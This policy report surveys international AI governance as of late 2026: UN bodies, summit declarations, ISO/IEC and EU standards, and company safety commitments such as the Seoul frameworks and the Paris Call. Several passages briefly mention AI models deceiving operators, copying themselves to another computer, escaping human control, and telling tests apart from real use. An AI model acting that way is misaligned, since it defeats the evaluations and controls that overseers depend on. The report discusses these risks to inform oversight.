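The UN has a far wider membership than the 28 countries represented at Bletchley Park. Its work on AI began with ethics. In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The United States was not then a member. The members declared that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that people should not cede life and death decisions to machines. China endorsed this but has kept its extensive system of public surveillance. UNESCO has had more practical influence through a questionnaire that dozens of governments have used to assess how ready they are to govern AI. Its members deliberately did not fix a single definition of AI because they expected any definition to need changing, so lawmakers had less to copy from UNESCO than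 from the OECD.

A second line of UN work dealt with institutions. The Secretary-General appointed an advisory body in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, among other things. That September, governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding annex to the Pact for the Future, and the signatories in Paris reaffirmed the two commitments. The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of 193 states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than two years after the final report.

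The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has very limited powers. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) described it as a "non-negotiating format" in which governments, companies, scientists and civil society exchange experience for two days a year. The UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and on staff from existing offices. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.

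The organisers consulted for six months before Geneva and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues found that only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly.

People who write to a UN consultation are a self-selected group, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion, but it helps explain the summit texts. More than 150 countries have none of the large computing centres used for AI, and 118 take no part in the main international initiatives on governing it, according to figures Camelli and de Mooij cite. For these governments, being left out is a more immediate risk than a model in California escaping control. As more governments joined the talks, their priorities took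 up more of the text. These countries will probably be reluctant to support an agreement that offers them nothing beyond safety, whatever its technical merits.

The great powers did not compromise with them in Geneva. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

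Before the session, Camelli and de Mooij had proposed that the Dialogue should work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" instead of another declaration. Governments would negotiate one framework with six annexes. The first would set out a common method for testing frontier models, and others would cover access to computing power and the alignment of national rules. Combining safety with access is sensible, given what governments asked for. But the General Assembly designed the Dialogue so that nobody negotiates there. Either the Assembly would have to change the mandate, which the review in May 2027 gives it a chance to do, or governments would have to negotiate somewhere else.

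The UN Security Council can impose duties on every member state. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair, and took up the subject again on 23 September 2026, the same month that leaders called for an international institution for AI. Council debates are not binding, so to create obligations it would have to pass a resolution, which needs nine of 15 votes and which any of the five permanent members can veto. The United States and China, where most frontier AI is developed, are both permanent members.

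### Do declarations take the place of action?

In November 2026 the AI100 project at Stanford University, which reviews the state of AI every five years, found that international talks had brought no progress on safety, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). Its experts also found that the declarations had no legal force and no effect on norms, and they noted that the discussion had moved from safety to economic gains. They thought rules would be possible only if the United States and China stopped treating AI as a contest and cooperated.

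Critics are right that the declarations have no legal force, and what happened to the Seoul thresholds supports the rest of their case. Ministers set a deadline for the thresholds and missed it, and no government had to explain why. Critics also suspect that summits do harm by letting politicians look busy, since a minister who has just signed a declaration on AI can tell voters that the government is dealing with the problem.

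Declarations do have some effect on norms. The OECD's definition of an AI system is now part of the law in Europe and the United States, and the UN's panel and Dialogue exist because governments first promised them in a non-binding text. Defenders of declarations can also cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was not binding but supplied most of the content for two treaties that governments adopted in 1966. However, those treaties took another ten years to enter into force, which weakens this defence because frontier models change greatly within two years.

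The declarations seem to have displaced very little regulation in the EU or the United States. The EU signed at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and still passed the AI Act. The Trump administration dislikes AI regulation and would hardly have introduced more of it without the summits. The declarations worked better where a permanent body was responsible for the next step, as at the OECD and the UN, than where responsibility passed from one summit host to another.

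### The Manchester Compact

Britain is a harder case for the defenders, because its government has explicitly put an international text ahead of a law. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement on AI, and presented the country as a neutral mediator, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and named the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact".

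The compact would rest on four "guardrails", which the government set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
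- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first of these. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's own AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The third is the most ambitious politically. In Seoul, ministers recognised a role for governments in "promoting credible external evaluations" of dangerous models. A compact that gave outside experts a real right to check would go well beyond that, and would be the first of these international texts to address how to verify whether developers are keeping their promises.

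Burnham will need agreement on this from the same G20 members whose ministers, three months earlier, had called on each other to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block any wording it dislikes. The Carolina Principles do allow for new rules on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot address, and an AI system that escapes human control is a good candidate. They also support international standards. Britain appears to be trying to use that support, since the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

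In early December 2026 the Manchester Compact is still only a British proposal. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government is spending another £500 million on testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. But if the talks in 2027 fail, Britain may end that year without either the compact or a dedicated law. Parliament could require British developers to report incidents and admit independent experts without waiting for the G20.

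## Technical standards and how they become rules

Technical standards can specify what a developer should do, which declarations leave open. Companies already follow thousands of them, including standards for Wi-Fi connections and the size of shipping containers. Two of the main organisations that write them are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, so experts from rival countries can work on a text without their governments making commitments to each other.

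### Cihon's case for standards

Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that standards bodies could spread safe practices across borders without a new treaty or agency. They had already done this for information security. By 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO's standard in that field. Standards bodies also have long experience of getting experts who disagree to settle on a text. Laboratories that publicly commit to the same standard learn something about each other's precautions without revealing their research, and Cihon hoped this would build trust between competitors.

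The argument depends on who gains from complying. A phone company follows the common protocol without being forced to, because nobody wants a phone that cannot call other phones. Cihon called rules of this kind "network standards". Safety standards are more like limits on pollution, and Cihon called these "enforced standards". The firm pays for the precautions while other people get much of the benefit, so it has a reason to cheat unless a regulator, a customer or an auditor makes it comply.

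Standards are harder to enforce the further an activity is from a sale. A customer can ask for a certificate for a product but has little reason to ask how the laboratory ran its experiments. Cihon therefore thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to appear unless AI researchers made a concerted effort. He also pointed out that the leading laboratories that were worried about the risks were missing from the standards committees. This limits the argument a good deal, because a frontier model can do harm during training or testing, before anyone has bought it.

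ISO 14001, ISO's standard on environmental management, is a partly encouraging precedent. Certification could cost $100,000 or more per facility, yet there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, partly because firms wanted to look good to regulators. The standard brought better practices to ordinary firms but, as Cihon acknowledged, did not solve the larger environmental problems.

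### How the ISO and IEC committee on AI works

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, known as SC 42, was created in 2017 and first met in April 2018. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating national members, 16 observers and six published standards for the committee. ISO now lists 58 standards.

The directives that ISO/IEC (2026) issue to all their committees divide the work into stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
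|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve the project, and at least five must offer experts (four in a small committee) | 12-week vote |
| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | No set period |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment until the chair judges that they have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and can suggest technical changes | 12-week vote |
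| Final draft | All national bodies vote again, with no more technical changes | 6-week vote |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Within 6 weeks |

A committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. Consensus at the committee stage means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, and under the directives, sustained opposition does not give a group a veto.

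A draft passes each of the last two votes only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

No single country can block a standard, because that takes negative votes from more than a quarter of the voters. Suppose a committee has 31 participating members. Three abstain, 19 vote for the draft and nine vote against, giving technical reasons. The draft passes the first test, because 19 of 28 votes is 68 percent. Six other national bodies also vote, five for and one against. Now ten of 34 votes are negative, which is 29 percent, so the draft fails. If its supporters persuade two of the nine opposing participating members to abstain, only eight of 32 votes are negative. That is exactly a quarter,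 so the draft passes.

The time limits in the table add up to less than a year, but the drafting between votes takes much longer. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard for AI in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's committee history (2024). The standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out at the end of 2023. ISO and IEC now cancel a project automatically if it has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

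### Four ways a voluntary standard gains force

The first way standards become rules is through trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members that regulate a product to use international standards where suitable ones exist. If a country writes a different rule, other members can challenge it, but they rarely do. Cihon cited figures from 2015 of about 25,000 notified measures, 473 concerns and six disputes.

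The trade agreement has wide gaps in how it applies to AI. It covers products and the processes directly related to them, so it does not cover basic research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers purely digital goods. A government can also depart from an international standard to deal with urgent problems of safety or national security, provided it notifies the other members and justifies the departure. The agreement can discourage rules that differ from the international standard, but it does not oblige a country with no AI rules to adopt any.

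Procurement makes standards binding more directly. Public buyers in the EU have to draw on European or international standards where they exist, and the US Department of Defense writes them into software contracts. A supplier that ignores a standard written into its contract is in breach. Large companies make similar demands of their own suppliers.

Certification gives firms reputational and financial reasons to follow a standard. An independent auditor checks a firm against the standard and issues a certificate, which the firm can show to customers. Following a standard may also lower a firm's insurance premiums and help protect it in a lawsuit.

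Standards have their strongest effect through a legal presumption of conformity. Since 1985 many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to "harmonised standards". In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that it asks a European standards organisation for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show for itself that the method meets the law. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law because of these effects.

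### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation oversees the AI it develops or uses. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Staff then assess the risks and the possible effects of each AI system on individuals and society, and choose measures to deal with them. They compare these measures with the 38 listed in an annex and must justify leaving any out. The organisation keeps records, audits itself, reviews the results and corrects any problems. It can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, as Anthropic did in 2025.

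An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives little information about whether a particular model is dangerous. The same certificate can cover a developer's harmless model and another that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The auditor checks that the company has a method for assessing risk and follows it, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard does not list dangerous capabilities to test for or specify any result that would oblige a developer to withhold a model. This report grades the standard as operating with outside checks, though those checks are on the organisation rather than its models.

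The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards define risk in terms of uncertainty, usually about whether an organisation will meet its objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company might therefore manage risks to its own objectives very well while still putting the public at risk of harm.

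A certificate still has some use, because management standards can get a company to keep the records that a later inspection would need. A firm that has never written down who may approve a release, or what to do after an incident, will be hard to inspect.

### Europe waits for its standards

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The law leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, so companies needed those standards before the duties took effect in August 2026.

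The European Commission requested standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the act was published. It gave CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, until April 2025 to produce them through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. In April CEN and CENELEC said that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). A new request then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. Companies were supposed to start complying that same month.

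In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives two reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The voluntary standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up their own authorities and procedures for assessing AI systems. The regulation therefore deferred the main duties for high-risk AI by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028.

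The first harmonised standard arrived soon afterwards. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. For now it changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims ("This standard changes everything"). It covers the provider's organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and the duty it helps companies to meet will not apply until December 2027. The other standards were still under development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

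The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies' work is late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It wanted to keep the expertise and the agreement among companies that a standards committee provides. This preference is reasonable, but it left the timetable dependent on committees that had already missed one deadline.

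### Standards for frontier models

None of this work deals directly with the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers developers to a code of practice instead. European Parliament Research noted that only a harmonised standard can give a developer the presumption of conformity.

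SC 42 has come closest to the problem of loss of control. In 2021 it agreed to a vote on starting a project on the "controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems", which led to a technical specification in 2024. In 2023 it agreed to a vote on guidance for human oversight. These projects concern AI systems in general and do not provide a test for whether a frontier model would deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer. In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, was working on a standard for measuring and certifying a system's ability to "fail safely". Cihon thought IEEE standards had fewer routes into law than those of ISO and IEC.

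Cihon wrote in 2019 that international standardisation had concentrated on market efficiency and ethics, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated that assessment. There still appears to be no ISO/IEC or European harmonised standard that specifies how to evaluate a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, or which results should stop its release. An international standard of that kind has only been proposed. The G7 asks developers to manage the risks from such capabilities in its Hiroshima code of conduct, but the code is voluntary. The joint test methods that government institutes are developing have not yet become formal standards.

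### Too slow, or too early?

Critics of relying on standards say they take too long to develop. ISO/IEC 42001 took about four years from advisory group to publication. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would double seven to twelve times in that period. A standard that named particular tests or capability levels at the start would be out of date by the time it was published.

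Defenders of technical standards can reply that process standards age more slowly, because a requirement to test a model before release, record the method and name the person who approved the release does not depend on current benchmarks. ISO and IEC also let committees publish a technical specification when they cannot settle everything in time for a full standard. But working faster can narrow participation. The small drafting group that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2025 drew on experts who were already active, which left less room for anyone who had not been able to afford to take part from the start.

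Nobody yet knows how to measure some of what a frontier standard would need to cover. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards includes clear requirements and reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reproducible test could still give a false result. Writing such a test into a standard might make matters worse, since developers could train their models to pass it and then cite the standard as proof of safety.

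ISO and IEC have a preliminary stage in which a committee can study a subject that is not yet mature for up to two years without committing itself to a standard. The committee could also begin with definitions and a common way to report what testers looked for, which tools the model had and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. Cihon argued that agreed definitions and measurements had helped make possible stronger agreements on nuclear testing and the environment. Common reporting would let governments compare evaluations without assuming that a model that passes is safe.

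### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the European work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that companies have much of the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It added that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

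That figure is not conclusive. The Commission has no official statistics on who the experts work for, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them. The count of "independents" is not very reassuring, because part of the complaint is that consultants do not disclose their clients. Head counts also do not measure how many paid hours each side can put into drafting.

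There is better evidence of outside influence in how the texts were drafted. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European consumer body ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI.

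The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Publishing affiliations would be an easy first step and show whether the complaint about dominance is right.

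### American, Chinese and European standards

Standards can favour a country's own firms, so governments compete over them. Observers cited by Cihon had found that Chinese standards for cloud computing and industrial software differed from international ones in ways that supported domestic industry, and nobody had challenged them under trade rules. Tanner and colleagues report that at the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that hosted the summit, is working on its own benchmarks. Europe has also diverged from international standards, so a company that sells AI worldwide may now want EN 18286 for European regulators and ISO/IEC 42001 for its customers elsewhere.

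The rivals have nevertheless stayed together in SC 42. Its chair, whose term runs to the end of 2027, is American, and the American standards institute provides the secretariat. In late 2024 its working group leaders came from countries including China, Japan, Canada and Ireland. SC 42 also has a formal arrangement to develop standards jointly with the European committee, so the split between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 need not be repeated in every standard.

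Multinational companies often push for common rules because they dislike complying with several different sets. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits. AI developers have not yet had to comply with a strict standard for frontier models, but they may lobby in the same way once one large market has one.

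## Safety promises by AI companies to governments

No standards body has yet specified when a frontier developer must hold back a model, so governments have asked developers to set that limit themselves. Typically, a government invites the leading companies to a summit, where their executives sign a list of promises. The main promise is usually to publish a safety framework, in which the company describes which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them.

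A company that breaks such a promise faces no fine, only bad publicity, which may discourage recruits and damage its relations with regulators. Some campaigners try to make this penalty stronger. The Future of Life Institute (2026), for example, grades companies twice a year to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

Seven companies made an early set of promises to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 on how well they kept these promises. The six highest scorers, with at least 66 percent each, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. This industry body publishes technical reports, partly to help companies keep such promises.

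### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu among them. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company took adequate precautions. It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples. It would assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and plan precautions to keep the risk below the thresholds. If no precautions could do that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025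 to publish their frameworks.

The clause on not developing or deploying a model makes no exception for a company whose competitors press ahead. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are good enough. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but nobody else has to approve the result. The commitments also allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the changes publicly. A company whose new model crosses a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and publish its reasons instead of withholding the model.

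In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

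*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and Cohere's set neither. The other eight companies that signed the commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The commitments are in operation at 12 companies, without outside checks, but the other eight have so far only agreed to them.

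### Have the companies kept their word?

In the first assessment, published just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the highest-scoring competitor on each criterion would have reached 54 percent, so much of the shortfall is not due to missing science. All 12 frameworks scored below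 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, which the Seoul thresholds depend on.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately used stricter criteria than the Seoul text, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company broke 82 percent of its promises. They also scored companies' documents, not their behaviour. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. SaferAI, which carried out the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

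More recent evidence suggests that the central promise has weakened. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. These companies signed in May 2024 without any such condition, although they could have argued as reasonably then as now that stopping alone may just hand the lead to someone less careful.

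The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out, so it is not a neutral judge. It also grades companies on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed a statement against superintelligence that it had published. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and has not done so.

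*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) supports the finding about weaker pledges, using a different method. It traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Material changes included those to a threshold, the strength of an obligation or the consequence of a test result. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

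The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks would fall to 48 percent. Zhu's other main result bears directly on the Seoul promise to explain changes in public. For the eight revisions that came with some explanation, the companies' accounts omitted 30 percent of the material changes. For another 34 percent, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Zhu relied on AI models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

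### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 had adopted a broader set of promises in 2023, the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on how they follow it through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the answers and invites companies to update them every year.

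The OECD's reporting system for the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct has no pass mark. The OECD lists participating companies under a Hiroshima brand but stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* proposed a council of governments, companies and others to review the reports and recommend improvements. That would bring the system closer to outside checking, though a council that only reads companies' own reports could miss a good deal.

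The reporting system is operating, but without outside checks, and participation has barely grown. The first round produced 25 reports, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* still counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026. Later that month the OECD released a shorter questionnaire to make it easier for small and medium-sized firms to take part, and OECD (2026) encouraged companies to report by 1 September for its next review. Reports from more small firms would raise the total but give governments little information about frontier models.

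### The company chiefs at Évian

None of the G7 leaders' texts from their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, mentioned the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues noted. The French hosts instead invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce, who joined the leaders for a working lunch on 17 June.

At a lunch with government leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for cooperation on access to frontier models, on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a chip trade that would exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The lunch produced no binding commitments, according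 to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) that governments should accept AI companies' offer on standards only if they and civil society help write the standards and compliance is compulsory. He thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules, and that purely technical standards would give them "the appearance of accountability but without substance".

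Wheeler's models come from finance. In 1989 the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which damages its access to financial markets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee set capital requirements for banks, which national regulators enforced. Neither arrangement needed a new treaty, and both relied on something the regulated party could not do without, such as a banking licence or access to foreign lenders. For AI developers the equivalent might be access to customers in the G7 countries, much as Ho and colleagues had suggested restricting imports of uncertified AI. But Wheeler was mostly concerned with competition and fair access to AI infrastructure, so his proposal would need extending to cover dangerous capabilities.

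The American government preferred a lighter approach. In late September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The list of signatories grew after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies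 (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers are also missing from both lists. The table compares the main developers' promises with the scores from Stelling and colleagues and the grades from the Future of Life Institute.

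| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% | Not graded | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | D+ | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | 18% | Not graded | No |
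| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | F | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | None | F | Yes |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Yes | No | None | D- | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | None | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None | F | No |

In the firmest pledge of the Paris Call, developers promise to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model they control, even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. This goes beyond Seoul by promising a reliable way to stop a model once a company has decided to do so. But the signatories did not agree on when developers must use these mechanisms. The pledge also cannot cover copies of an open model that other people run on their own computers.

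The developers' promise on independent evaluation is much looser. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows testing by a few evaluators of its choice could continue as before. The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks and failures of control, but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments made a clearer promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

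The Paris Call is so far only a written agreement, and even its wording on verification differs between the published versions. The French and Dutch governments' texts list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text leaves it out.

### Do promises become law?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call is weak, and notes that the Call contains no shared risk limits. The wording supports CeSIA's criticism, since it does not require companies to name any limits, whereas in Seoul each company had to name one of its own.

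Defenders of voluntary promises can reply that enforceable rules come later. Once leading companies have adopted a practice, it is harder for them to tell lawmakers that it is impossible, and lawmakers have a text to work from. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best-known example. The AI Act places legal duties on developers whose models pose systemic risks, and they can sign the code to show that they comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework much like those promised in Seoul, but with tighter rules. The framework's risk levels must be "measurable", and at least one must be beyond the model's current capabilities. Signatories must review the framework at least once a year and send the AI Office any update within five business days, explaining what changed and why.

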